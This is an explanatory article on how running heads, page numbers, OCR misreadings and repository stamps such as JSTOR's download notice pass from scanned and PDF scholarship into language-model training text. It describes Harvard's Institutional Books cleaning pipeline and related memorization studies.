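# Scan stamps, running heads and page numbers from digitized scholarship in language model output

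## How marks on a scholarly page end up in training text

Large language models learn to write by predicting existing text, including scholarly articles and books stored as scans or PDF files. Software has to convert each file to plain text before a model can train on it. The conversion keeps the author's sentences, but it often also keeps the journal's name, the page number and the library's download notice. Page debris is text like this, which belongs to the page or its digital copy rather than the author's argument but remains in the running text after conversion. Researchers have found some of it in model output, though direct evidence of library notices in generated prose is limited.

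An invented sentence from a history journal shows what happens. In print it begins near the foot of page 212 and ends at the top of page 213, with the page turning after the hyphen:

> The harbour court kept no separate roll for foreign merchants,³ and its clerks seem to have thought the distinction unim- / portant until the wool trade moved north.

Note 3 stands in small type under the last line of page 212. Below it a digital library has added a notice, and the article's short title runs across the top of page 213. A practised reader passes over all of this. The text that software extracts from the file might look like this:

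```
The harbour court kept no separate roll for foreign
merchants,3 and its derks seem to have thought the
distinction unim-
3. The earliest surviving roll dates from 1391.
This content downloaded from 192.0.2.14 on Tue, 4 Mar 2014
All use subject to JSTOR Terms and Conditions
THE HARBOUR COURT 213
portant until the wool trade moved north.
```

| In the extracted text | What it is | Where it came from |
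|---|---|---|
| merchants,3 | note number, no longer raised | printer |
| derks | "clerks", with "cl" misread as "d" | conversion |
| unim- ... portant | word split at the end of a line | printer |
| 3. The earliest surviving roll ... | footnote | author's words, printer's placement |
| This content downloaded from ... | repository stamp | digital library |
| THE HARBOUR COURT | running head | printer |
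| 213 | page number | printer |

The extracted text of real articles can be worse. In Pace's *Never to Be Naught* (1997), a *Musical Times* article on the composer Pascal Dusapin, one sentence breaks off after the word "end". Before it resumes, there is a footnote, the running foot, the page number, a JSTOR notice, and a dozen or so lines of stray letters and dashes where the software processed a musical score as text. Elsewhere, a full advertisement for a premiere, with telephone and fax numbers, appears between "outside of the" and "trombonist's".

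### Printers, repositories and accidents

Printers put running heads, page numbers, end-of-line hyphens and footnotes on the page deliberately, for the person reading it. Someone who opens a bound volume in the middle can see from the running head which article this is. *Providing running headers and footers in PDF documents*, a guideline from the web standards body W3C, still recommends them for that purpose. The hyphen serves the line, which ran out of room. *Document Interchange*, a chapter of Adobe's manual for the PDF format, classes it as an incidental result of layout, outside the document's real content. (A web copy of that very page opens with its own page number, 888, and splits "disabilities" and "elements" at the ends of lines.)

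Footnotes fit the definition of debris least well, because the author wrote them and only their position comes from the page layout. *Extract Text from a PDF*, in the manual for the widely used extraction library pypdf, lists where to place footnotes among the questions that have no clear answer.

Libraries and repositories add their own marks. Scanners capture ownership stamps along with the printed text, and software inserts download notices into the digital file. One article can collect marks from several institutions. Pace's article carries JSTOR's notice at the foot of each page and sits behind a cover sheet from his university's repository, with terms of reuse and a request to cite the publisher's version. Such notices caused problems before language models were involved. DeRose (2024), in *Can LLMs help with XML?*, recalls that Google Ngrams, which counts words in Google's scanned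 books, used to show "digital" and "electronic" in old works because it counted notices about the digitized edition as part of the book.

Accidental conversion errors occur when software misreads letters, or reads straight across two columns and joins the halves of unrelated sentences. Pace's "Whilst" became "VTTILST", and the composer Iannis Xenakis's first name became "lannis", with a lowercase L. Such mistakes recur because the same software misreads the same typeface in the same way. DeRose reports that Google Ngrams long showed high frequencies for the word "aaaociated".

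Accidents other than misreading also add marks to training text. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, traces the formatting of Books3, the largest source of books in the open training corpus The Pile, to a conversion script that ran a standard converter on its default settings, which wrote headings with "#" signs. No one appears to have deliberately chosen that format for a large body of novels used to train language models.

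### Why extraction keeps them

A PDF file is a set of instructions for drawing pages. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a conversion tool from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how a PDF stores the paper's own title. The file lists the title one character at a time, each with its font, size and position. The first character is in bold, at a size of about 24.8, roughly 71 units across the page and 709 up; the next is 86 units across. Large type is the only hint that this is a title. A PDF may also split words. In an example from pypdf's manual, the file stores "test" as "te" and "st", with a small spacing adjustment between them.

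Extraction therefore means rebuilding the text from positions. The system in *New Methods for Metadata Extraction from Scientific Literature* (2017) first reads the characters and their coordinates, then groups them into words, lines and zones, and finally decides on a reading order, the sequence in which to join the zones. The order in which the file stores the text is a poor guide because, as *pdfPapers* (2021) points out, the parts of a single paragraph can be stored in any order. Position on the page is usually a better guide, but it also puts the debris inside the sentence. In the invented journal, the footnote and the notice come below "unim-" on page 212, and the running head comes above "portant" on page 213. Software that correctly reads both pages from top to bottom therefore places all three between the two halves of the word.

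A PDF can mark its running heads as "pagination artifacts", distinct from real content, as W3C's *Techniques for WCAG 2.0* explains. It can also encode the printer's hyphen as U+00AD instead of the ordinary U+002D, so that software doesn't have to guess whether "unim-" is half a word. Both depend on tags, which publishers mostly leave out. In *Uncovering the New Accessibility Crisis in Scholarly PDFs*, Kumar and Wang (2024) ran 19,997 papers from 2014 to 2023 through Adobe's accessibility checker and found that 12.6 percent had tags for reading order. The true share is probably lower, since they had excluded files that would not open or that the checker could not process. Their sample also leaves out the older back issues that libraries have scanned. A file can also pass the test for reading order without marking its running heads correctly.

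According to pypdf's manual, software can make educated guesses about headers and page numbers in a PDF without tags but can never be certain. The manual leaves open whether extraction *should* return them, since page numbers are necessary for citing a passage but not for assembling a training corpus. Common tools have tended to return everything. *Extracting Body Text from Academic PDF Documents for Text Mining* (2020) found that two of them, pdftotext and PDFBox, mix body text with the rest. Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) warn in *SEFORA*, a collection of student essays, that simple extraction can still interleave headers and footers with the text. A converted copy of their own paper has a footnote's web address between "pro-" and "duce".

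Corpus builders try to identify marginal text and remove it. For *S2ORC* (2019), Lo, Wang and colleagues used a parser that labels headers and footers, and removed them from 8.1 million open-access papers. The tool in *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) removes any marginal text that recurs on more than half the pages, ignoring differences in digits.

A scanned page is a picture with no text characters in it, so optical character recognition (OCR) has to find the lines of print and match the shapes to letters. It orders the text by position on the page, so a running head is normally the first line of the output and a page number is the first or last. But *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes the cleaning of a large collection of scanned books, reports that OCR engines put headers and footers in unexpected places in some languages, especially those written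 vertically.

Many scanners store the OCR result as a hidden layer behind the page image. PDF text extraction can then read that layer and copy every misreading in it. The same page can also contain text that didn't go through OCR. In Pace's article, the JSTOR notice is extracted without errors on every page, while the prose above it contains "VTTILST" and "lannis". This is probably because JSTOR's software wrote the notice into the file as characters, whereas OCR had to recover the prose from an image.

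### What training does with it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model so that the token that really does come next gets a higher probability. The quantity to be lowered is a sum with one term for each token in the corpus:

−log p(token | the tokens before it)

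The loss term for "213" counts as much as the one for "merchants". In Freeburg's general formula, *c* is a document's content and *f* is the conversion it went through, and the model trains on *f*(*c*), never on *c*. Lists of what a corpus contains usually describe *c*, the content before conversion.

Research on noisy training data only partly covers page debris. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) treats a corpus as a mixture of clean text and noise and studies the prediction loss of models trained on the mixture, in one case with 5 percent random noise. A model can learn little from random characters except how common each one is, but page debris follows patterns. Page numbers rise by one, a running head returns every page or two, and a download notice has fixed wording around a few changing details. A model lowers its loss by learning these patterns,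 just as it does by learning grammar.

The invented sentence breaks after "unim-". A model trained only on clean prose would put nearly all its probability on "portant" coming next. A model trained on many extracted pages would predict better if it left some probability for a note number or a notice. After the running head, it would do better still to return to "portant", which means connecting it to "unim-" across four lines of other text. This is an inference from how training works, and it doesn't show how far any actual model has learned to do this.

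Freeburg's measurements come closest to a test. In five base models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, deleting chapter and section headings made the prose after them harder to predict, but changing only the symbols that marked the headings made no difference. The models were evidently using short, free-standing lines as cues to what follows. A running head is a different kind of cue from an author's heading, because it falls wherever the page ends. The same study found that base models did not restore headings when they continued prose that had none, so a model can learn to use a mark without printing it unprompted.

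A base model, fresh from pretraining, continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant by using example answers and rewarding responses that people or automatic graders prefer. This changes what the model tends to write, and an answer with a page number in mid-sentence is unlikely to earn a reward. It is harder to say how much of the earlier learning remains. In a synthetic reasoning task, *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) found that errors in the last token of pretraining examples changed where later reward-based training started, but hardly changed how much of it the model needed. That task is very different from scholarly prose, but an assistant that never prints running heads may still have learned to predict them, so base models are the better place to look for these marks.

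### Four ways debris can show in output

The clearest case is a word-for-word copy, in which the model prints "THE HARBOUR COURT 213" in the middle of a paragraph and a search of the training corpus finds the same string. The search is necessary because a model can also copy such text from a document the user has pasted in, in which case the output is not evidence about training.

A model can instead reproduce the fixed wording of a mark and invent the details. It might write "This content downloaded from" followed by an address and a date that never appeared in any file. A search for the complete line will find nothing, but the fixed words still identify it as a download notice. The invented details show that the model has learned which parts of the notice vary.

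Sometimes the debris leaves no words behind, only traces of the page layout. Lines break every ten words or so for no reason, "merchants,3" points to a note that does not exist, or "unim- portant" appears with a gap in the middle. *pdfPapers* explains that once extraction has replaced the line break with a space, dehyphenation (the rejoining of split words) may no longer recognize the two halves as one word. These traces are weaker evidence than a copied notice, since a stray digit or an odd line break can have other causes.

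Finally, a model can learn debris as if it were content. It might date the article on the harbour court to 2014, the year in the download notice, or use a term that exists only because software merged two columns, as happened with "vegetative electron microscopy". The same kind of error made the word "digital" appear in Google Ngrams results for old books. A model's sentence containing such an error is grammatical and its claim may be plausible, so an investigator has to trace it to a particular page to show the error's source.

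## Harvard's scanned books: counting and removing page debris

The fullest count of page debris comes from Harvard Library's books, which it began scanning with Google in 2006. In June 2025 the Institutional Data Initiative, a group within the Harvard Law School Library, released the OCR text of 983,004 public-domain volumes in about 250 languages, largely for training language models. Harvard Law School's *Food for AI thought and the library initiative improving AI's digital diet* reports that people had downloaded the text more than 45,000 times.

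A year later, *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) described a pipeline that cleans this text and reported how much it deletes. By then, several developers had trained language models on the earlier release. The pipeline starts from the existing OCR and does not use the page images. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) described a pipeline for historical newspapers that instead cuts each scan into blocks and runs OCR again on every block.

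| Mark | Deleted | Average per volume | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-line hyphens | 2,322,246,287 | about 2,360 | 640 hours |
| Page numbers | 433,722,448 | 441 | 2.5 hours |
| Running heads and feet | 272,583,638 lines | 277 | 927 hours |

Page numbers appeared in 99.7 percent of volumes, and running heads or feet in 77.3 percent. These figures measure training text, not model output.

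They also count deletions, which are not quite the same as debris. The collection has about 386 million scanned pages, so the pipeline deleted more "page numbers" than there are pages. Even if every page had one number, about 47 million of the deletions must have been something else. Missed marks lower the counts instead, and Lowry-Duda and colleagues give no error rate for any of the three rules.

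The debris makes up a small share of the text's characters. If a running head averages 30 characters, the deleted ones total about 8 billion, or one percent of the original 828 billion. But a page averages only about 2,100 characters, so the uncleaned text is interrupted roughly that often, in many cases in the middle of a sentence.

### Running heads

A running head repeats from page to page and the author's sentences normally don't. The pipeline uses that difference, in five steps:

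1. It takes the top five and bottom five lines of each page. One line at each end would not be enough, because some books have heads of several lines and OCR engines place them inconsistently.
2. It strips the spaces at either end of each line and ignores any line shorter than six characters.
3. It breaks each remaining line into overlapping strings of five characters, called 5-grams, and condenses them into a signature of 128 numbers by a method called MinHash.
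4. It uses the signatures to find lines with a similarity of at least 0.85. It compares heads only with heads and feet only with feet.
5. It deletes a line if at least three such instances, counting the line itself, fall within a span of five pages.

Requiring three instances in five pages allows for books with different heads on left and right pages. If the journal's name is on every left-hand page, it appears three times in pages 142 to 146. But in a bound journal the right-hand head is often the article's title, and a short article may have only two right-hand pages that carry it. The rule would leave both of those heads in the text.

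The similarity in step 4 is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of 5-grams that two lines share, divided by the number of different 5-grams in the two lines together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The line "142 THE JOURNAL OF POLITICAL ECONOMY" has 36 characters and therefore 32 5-grams, beginning with "142 T", "42 TH" and "2 THE". On the next left-hand page the number is 144. Only those three 5-grams contain the changed digit, so the two lines share the other 29. Together they have 29 + 3 + 3 = 35 distinct 5-grams, and 29/35 is 0.83, just under the threshold.

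When the page number is at the end of the line, its last digit belongs to only one 5-gram, "Y 142". If only that digit changes, the two lines share 31 of 33 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.94. When the number goes from 148 to 150, two digits change and the lines share 30 of 34, a similarity of 0.88, which still passes.

Printers commonly set page numbers in the outer corners, which puts them before the head on a left-hand page and after it on a right-hand page. Where the OCR joins number and head on one line, left-hand heads should therefore survive more often. With a three-digit number in front, a line has to be 41 characters long to reach 0.85. With the number behind and only its last digit changing, 17 characters are enough. (If the OCR gives the number a line of its own, the heads match exactly and the problem doesn't arise.)

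Lowry-Duda and colleagues say they tuned the threshold to tolerate roughly one typo or one changed digit in a fairly short running head. It does tolerate a changed digit at the end of the line, but a misread letter in the middle alters five 5-grams. In the 36-character line, that leaves 27 shared out of 37, or 0.73, which is below the threshold. The heads that remain after cleaning are therefore probably misspelled more often than those removed, though nobody appears to have measured this.

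In practice the threshold is softer than these figures suggest, because the pipeline never computes the exact similarity of every pair of lines. For each of 128 hash functions, MinHash gives every 5-gram in a line a number and keeps the smallest. The chance that two lines agree on any one of the 128 results is about equal to their Jaccard similarity. The pipeline then uses datasketch, an open-source library, to divide the 128 results into *b* bands of *r* numbers each. Two lines match if all the numbers agree in at least one band. For lines with similarity *s*, the probability of a match is

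1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The library chooses *b* and *r* to suit the threshold. For 0.85 and 128 numbers, with its default weighting of errors, that works out at 8 bands of 16:

| Pair of lines | Exact similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Number at the end, 142 and 144 | 0.94 | 97% |
| Number at the end, 148 and 150 | 0.88 | 69% |
| Number in front, 142 and 144 | 0.83 | 33% |
| One misread letter in the middle | 0.73 | 5% |

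A pair under the threshold can still match, and a pair over it can be missed, according to datasketch's manual page *MinHash LSH*.

The removal step also misses very short titles. The running head "EMMA" stays in the text because, at four characters, it is too short to be a candidate for removal. "EMMA 213" is long enough, but the running heads on successive pages share too few 5-grams to match, and the line has too many letters to count as a page number.

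The number of lines removed also varies by language. The pipeline removed 0.91 lines per page from English books and 0.66 from French ones, but only 7.9 lines per *book* from Mandarin Chinese ones. Lowry-Duda and colleagues sampled the output and found that detection was less accurate for languages with vertical writing, probably because of the misplaced heads mentioned earlier. The six-character minimum may also contribute, since many Chinese titles are two to four characters long.

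### Page numbers

The rule for page numbers needs no comparison between pages, which is why it took two and a half hours where the one for running heads took 927. The pipeline deletes a line if it

- is among the top or bottom five on its page,
- has at most eight characters,
- contains at least one numeric character, and
- contains at most one character, apart from spaces, that is not numeric.

"213" and "p 42" both meet these conditions. A number with a dash on each side does not, because the dashes are two non-numeric characters. Nor does "xiv", since OCR engines usually write Roman numerals as ordinary letters. The rule also excludes Chinese numerals, which Unicode classes as letters. Counting them as numbers could have caused real text to be removed, such as a short line meaning "ten years".

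After the pipeline divides the text into sentences, it makes a second pass and deletes any "sentence" that is only a short number.

This works as intended on most books, with a median of 1.06 deletions per page. About 13,000 books had three or more deletions per page. *The American ready reckoner*, a book of multiplication tables for tradesmen, had the most, at 8.7 per page. The OCR had put each cell of its tables on a separate line, so a price or a product looked like a page number. The ten books with the highest rates are all full of tables.

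The same error also affects footnotes, where it is less conspicuous. OCR engines often put the number of a footnote or caption on its own line, and the rule then deletes it along with the page number. The text of the note stays, as does the raised number in the sentence that refers to it. In the invented article on the harbour court, "merchants,3" would point to a note that no longer has a number. A model that writes note numbers that match no numbered note could have learned to do so from cleaned text.

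### Hyphens

Some hyphens at the end of a line belong to the word, so the pipeline compares three possible repairs for each one:

- join the halves, so that "informa- / tion" becomes "information";
- join them but keep the hyphen, so that "mother-in- / law" becomes "mother-in-law";
- keep the hyphen and put a space after it, as for a dash that happened to fall at the end of a line.

It scores each version by how common its character sequences are, using strings of one to five characters from a window of ten characters on either side of the hyphen. The estimated probability of a string *w* is

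P(w) ≈ (count of w + k) / (number of n-grams seen + k × vocabulary size), with k = 0.001

The small constant *k* keeps the estimate from being zero. If a string has never occurred, the pipeline drops its first character and multiplies the probability of what remains by 0.4. For example, if "m-por" has never occurred, its score is 0.4 × P("-por"). If "-por" has never occurred either, the score is 0.16 × P("por").

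This lets the method repair a word that is new to it. For "unim- / portant", the joined version contains "impor" and "mport", which also appear in "important" and "importance". The hyphenated version contains "m-por", which is rare in any book, so the method chooses the joined version.

The counts come from two equally weighted models, a general one built from up to 30 books in the language and one built from the volume itself. The volume's model covers its names and technical terms, while the general model helps with long words that occur only once in the book. Lowry-Duda and colleagues call the scoring naive because it treats the overlapping strings as independent. They found that a more exact language model nearly always ranked the three options in the same order but took about ten seconds longer per book.

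When a line ended in a hyphen, the pipeline deleted the hyphen and joined the halves in about 89 percent of cases, kept the hyphen in 7 percent, and kept it with a space in 4 percent. If those choices were correct, the common shortcut of deleting every line-end hyphen would usually work, but it would have made nearly 290 million errors here. That estimate comes from the pipeline's 2.32 billion deletions, which at 89 percent imply about 2.6 billion line-end hyphens. The sample code in pypdf's *Post processing in text extraction* uses the shortcut, and the page lists names such as "Lopez-Ferreras" and "VGG-19" among its known failures.

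The Harvard method also mishandles another case on that list, the minus sign at the end of a line. In a calculus textbook, the OCR had already scattered the fraction bars and minus signs of several exercises across different lines. The pipeline then deleted some of them as hyphens and attached another to the expression below it, which turned "4x-7" into "-4x-7". Lowry-Duda and colleagues consider such cases rare, but expect them to be concentrated in mathematical and technical books.

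Words that break at the foot of a page are harder, because the pipeline repairs hyphens *before* it removes running heads and page numbers. In the invented article, none of the three repairs can produce "unimportant", since "portant" is on the next page. If the later steps then removed the download notice and the running head, the text would read something like this:

> its derks seem to have thought the distinction unim- 3. The earliest surviving roll dates from 1391. portant until the wool trade moved north.

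The misreading "derks" remains because the pipeline is not designed to correct individual OCR errors, as does the footnote, because its wording occurs only once.

### A notice from the back cover

The rule for running heads misses library notices that appear once per book. The most frequently missed notice in Harvard's books told borrowers to return the book by the last date stamped and warned that "a fine of five cents a day is incurred" after that.

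It was printed matter from the back cover. An earlier step is supposed to separate out such pages by classifying every page as main text or as front or back matter, and it was 97 percent accurate in tests. But its mistakes more often leave a cover page in the main text than remove a page of main text. Handwriting, stamps and bookplates on cover pages produce garbled OCR text, which is harder to classify.

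The notice was discovered only when the pipeline compared paragraphs across the whole collection. The pipeline reduced each of 1.39 billion paragraphs to a 128-bit fingerprint and treated two paragraphs as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most five bits. There were too many paragraphs to compare every pair, so the software cut each fingerprint into six bands. Five differing bits can affect at most five bands, so any two near-duplicates must match exactly in at least one. The software therefore only had to sort the fingerprints by each band in turn and compare those with the same value in that band.

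This produced 51.2 million clusters of repeated text. The two largest were versions of the fine notice, with 21,056 and 19,072 copies. Every copy was the last paragraph of its book, so about 4 percent of the volumes ended with the notice. Lowry-Duda and colleagues deleted all 40,128 copies before releasing the cleaned text.

The next largest clusters were scraps of tables, such as rows of "Do." for "ditto". A filter for garbled text might catch these. The fine notice, however, is correct, fluent English, and a reader who saw it at the end of one book would have no reason to think it was a processing error. It is the debris in the collection most similar to a repository stamp, since an institution added it in fixed wording to thousands of unrelated works.

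The pipeline also measured how predictable each paragraph was to a small base model with 0.6 billion parameters. The most predictable paragraph came from an index of patents, where the OCR had read down a column and produced "General Electric Company." over and over. The model needed about 0.03 bits per byte to encode it, compared with a median of 1.5 for the collection. Repetition within a passage makes text very easy to predict, even for a small model. The result is less informative about the fine notice, which occurs once per book, so a model could predict it only by remembering it from training.

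### Deleting the marks or labelling them

The project deliberately deletes running heads and page numbers, although it avoids deletion elsewhere. It tags tables of contents, indexes, bibliographies and most repeated paragraphs but leaves them in place, so that each user can decide what to filter out. Lowry-Duda and colleagues grant that running heads and page numbers help readers find and cite a passage, but point out that these marks follow the division into pages, while the cleaned text follows sentences and paragraphs. Once the page boundaries are gone, what remains of the marks is mostly "recurring noise and fragments". Anyone who needs them can use the earlier release.

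This is a good reason for someone assembling prose to train a model, but a weaker one for historians and librarians, who are also intended users. The HathiTrust Research Center's *Extracted Features Dataset [v.0.2]*, which supplies word counts for books in a large shared digital library, keeps headers, body text and footers separate. According to its documentation, repeated headers distort word counts but also help to identify the parts of a document. The centre's text-preparation tool, *ht text prep*, has functions that researchers use to remove running heads from their downloaded copies.

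Page numbers are also hard to reconstruct. In the calculus textbook with the stray minus signs, printed page 426 is the 448th page of the scan, so counting scanned pages gives the wrong citation.

The greatest loss that Lowry-Duda and colleagues describe is in a German-language history of the Austro-Hungarian technical military academy. Its footnotes repeatedly cite the same war archive, in almost the same words and always at the foot of the page. The rule for running feet removed many of them as debris, and mentions of the archive fell from 137 to 64. A reader of the cleaned text would find some claims missing their citations and other citations still in the middle of paragraphs.

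Labeling the running heads and page numbers instead of deleting them would have made such mistakes reversible. This would have required about 706 million tags, in a file that already has tags around 1.39 billion paragraphs. Someone training a model could then have dropped all the labeled text with one setting, while a historian could have kept the footnotes to the war archive. The paper leaves better treatment of marginal text to future work.

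## The JSTOR download notice: what a model can learn from a repeated stamp

JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals, puts its download notice on every page of a file, whereas Harvard's notice about library fines came only at the end of a book. In 2014 JSTOR's notice had this form:

```
This content downloaded from ADDRESS on WEEKDAY, DAY MONTH YEAR TIME
All use subject to JSTOR Terms and Conditions
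```

The address in the notice is the IP address from which someone requested the file. One copy of Pace's article on Dusapin gives 217.112.157.7 and 09:06:50 AM on Monday, 13 October 2014. The address and time are the same on every page of a download. Someone who downloads the article a minute later gets a copy with the new time on every page.

JSTOR has changed the wording only slightly over the years, as notices from six files show:

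| Downloaded | Time | End of the second line |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 18:33:14 UTC | JSTOR Terms and Conditions |
| October 2014 | 09:06:50 AM | JSTOR Terms and Conditions |
| September 2017 | 02:44:03 UTC | link to the terms (http) |
| May 2019 | 12:25:09 UTC | link to the terms (https) |
| February 2022 | 20:27:47 UTC | link to the terms (https) |
| February 2024 | 19:17:05 +00:00 | link to the terms (https) |

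Text extraction adds further variations. In *Perspectives of the Cultural History in Latvia* (2011), a book chapter downloaded in 2022, runs of unreadable characters surround the address and time. The notice comes between JSTOR's cover page and the chapter's first page number, 91. In *Everywhere and Nowhere*, an essay on the sociology of literature, the cover page is gibberish but the notice below it is readable. Each character in the gibberish is consistently replaced by another, so "JSTOR" always appears as "=/.ZH". The cover page's font probably lacks a correct table for converting its shapes back into letters, while the notice uses a different font.

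Other services mark their files differently. The preprint server arXiv prints one stamp, sideways in the left margin of the first page, with the paper's identifier, version, subject and date. Extraction software sometimes returns this stamp backwards or one letter per line. The biology server bioRxiv repeats a notice on every page, with the paper's identifier and a warning that the paper has not been peer reviewed. IEEE, a publisher of engineering journals, names the subscribing institution and the time of download at the foot of each page. The arXiv and bioRxiv stamps are the same for everyone who downloads a given version of a paper, while JSTOR's and IEEE's identify a particular download.

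### What the notice costs to predict

The training loss for a token, −log *p*, is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/256 has a loss of eight bits.

Once "This content downloaded" has appeared, "from" is close to certain and costs almost nothing. The address is much harder to predict. As Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, note, such an address is a 32-bit number, which people write as four numbers from 0 to 255. There are 2³² of them, about 4.3 billion. A model with no information about which is likely would give each a probability of 1/2³², so any address would cost

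−log₂(1/2³²) = 32 bits

A model that has learned which addresses universities use would need fewer bits on average. By the same reasoning, a time within a ten-year span takes about 28 bits, because ten years contain about 316 million seconds and log₂ of that is about 28. The weekday adds nothing to this total for a model that has learned the calendar. "Mon" takes log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, but it rules out six dates in seven, so the date takes 2.8 fewer bits.

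From the second page on, the model can copy the notice from an earlier page. The notice has eleven parts that vary between downloads: the four numbers in the address and the weekday, day, month, year, hour, minute and second. If the model gives each part a probability of 0.99, its total loss on all eleven is 0.16 bits. Over a twenty-page article, the loss on addresses and times would be about 1,200 bits for a model that could not copy, compared with about 63 for one that can, of which 60 come from the first page.

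The place where the notice begins remains hard to predict. If a journal page has 650 tokens and nothing in the text shows where the page ends, the notice's position adds about 11 bits per page to the model's loss. The token that begins the notice accounts for log₂ 650, or 9.3 bits, and the small probability that the model has to reserve for a notice everywhere else accounts for another 1.4.

| Part of the notice | First page | Later pages |
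|---|---|---|
| Where it begins | about 11 bits | about 11 bits |
| Fixed words | near 0 | near 0 |
| Address | up to 32 | near 0 |
| Date and time | up to 28 | near 0 |

After the first page, it is far harder to predict when the notice will appear than what it will say. A model can predict the timing better by learning how long pages usually are, or by using other text left over from the page layout. In Pace's article, the running foot, "THE MUSICAL TIMES / NOVEMBER 1997 17", comes directly before the notice. A model can use the foot to predict the notice, so most of the 11 bits of loss shift from the notice to the foot.

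These sums assume that the model processes the whole article at once, which older models usually did not. The training sequences for Pythia, a family of open base models, were 2,049 tokens long, or about three journal pages. A twenty-page article fills about seven such sequences, and the first notice in each has no earlier one for the model to copy. Addresses and times would then take about 420 bits rather than 63, which is still far less than without copying.

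A base model that has learned all this should invent an IP address and repeat it at the foot of the next page. If the address changed from page to page, that would mean the model had learned the wording of the notice but not that its details stay constant within a file.

### Page numbers and running heads

A model can predict the notice by copying it from the previous page, but page numbers and running heads require different rules. For the page number, the model has to add one to the previous number. If left- and right-hand pages have different running heads, it has to copy the head from two pages back, which in a sequence of three pages it can do only on the third.

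Models do learn rules of this kind. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied passages that Pythia models could reproduce from their training corpus, The Pile. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 exactly. One such passage is the sequence of numbers from 181 to 202. Another lists seasons of the Turkish Third Football League, repeating the same heading with the years increasing by one, much like a running head with a page number. Its continuation occurs only once in the corpus, so the model probably followed the pattern rather than remembering the text.

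The study sorted memorized passages by their likely cause:

| Category | Rule | 70 million parameters | 12 billion parameters | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | at least 6 copies in the corpus | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | repeats or counts | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | neither of these | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

The larger model has about 170 times as many parameters but reconstructed fewer than twice as many passages. Even very small models evidently learn to continue simple patterns, so a model would not need to be large to learn that page numbers rise.

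Prashanth and colleagues also report a sudden rise in reconstruction near the end of the largest model's training, and suggest that the model had begun to generalize more complex templates. Their counts do not support this. The printed share rises from 3.0 to 4.1 percent between the last two checkpoints, but the 55,114 passages classed as reconstruction are only 2.9 percent of the final total.

The study examined 64 tokens at a time, so it could not have found page numbers in their usual setting, where successive numbers are hundreds of tokens apart. It would also have missed most of what a model learns about the JSTOR notice, which is about 35 tokens long. If the address falls in the part that the model has to produce, a plausible invented address counts as a failure, even when every fixed word is right. The study's definition leaves out partial memorization, as its authors acknowledge.

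### Thousands of notices that almost match

The JSTOR notices in a corpus are near-duplicates, and several experiments have measured how well models memorize such text. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and planted ten versions of each passage in a public-domain book. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the 100 altered books and tested whether they could use its predictions to tell planted passages from similar unseen ones. They scored the test by the chance that it ranks a planted passage above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

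| What the book contained | Score | Share of the effect of exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 | 100% |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens changed | 0.87 | about 90% |
| Ten versions, 8 tokens changed | 0.84 | about 80% |
| Ten versions, 16 tokens changed | 0.78 | about 60% |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens changed | 0.68 | about 30% |
| One copy | 0.59 | 0% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between one copy and ten exact copies remains. The group's later results are similar. Near-duplicates with 10 percent of their text changed keep 60 to 80 percent of the effect, according to an Imperial College London news report, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026).

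About a third of a JSTOR notice changes from one download to the next, a proportion similar to the case in which Shilov and colleagues changed 32 tokens. They changed tokens at random positions, so any given token stayed the same in most versions, whereas the changes in the notice always fall in the same slots. The notice's fixed words therefore resemble exact copies repeated in every stamped file, and a model should learn them much better than one would expect from the figure of 0.68. Repetition across files doesn't help the model learn the address in this way.

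The notice is repeated on every page, so a twenty-page article contains twenty copies. That would be plenty for a model to learn it if the copies were in separate documents. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorization, includes tests in which researchers planted one of two paraphrases in the training text. The models began to favor the planted wording after as few as four copies. Prashanth and colleagues found that repetition beyond about five copies hardly raised the chance of memorization.

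Copies on neighbouring pages probably contribute less to memorization. Once the model can copy the address from the page before, it predicts the later copies with almost no loss, so training on them does little to make it memorize the address. The planted passages in *Mosaic Memory* were on average thousands of tokens apart, too far for the model to copy one from another. Copying also makes memorization harder to measure. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's accuracy after training with the best accuracy possible from the context alone. For a string of pure repetition both accuracies are 1.00, so a perfect continuation is no evidence that the model remembers the string. The same is true of an address already in the prompt.

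Larger models may also connect notices whose wording differs. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. If this extends to short notices, a large model could treat JSTOR's 2014 and 2024 wordings as one notice.

#### Why deduplication misses them

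Corpus builders remove repeated text partly to prevent memorization, but the common methods are poorly suited to these notices. One method deletes any string of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the corpus. The JSTOR notice has fewer than 50 tokens, even when its details match from one file to another. The longest stretch that always matches is the second line, at about ten tokens.

The notice can also hide duplicate articles. If two people download the same article, their different notices make the extracted texts differ on every page. Elazar and colleagues looked for duplicate documents by computing a code from each document's full text and counting matching codes. That test would count the two downloads as different documents, so both can stay in the corpus and the model trains on the article twice. Methods that look for approximate matches should still catch them, since the notices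 are a small part of the text.

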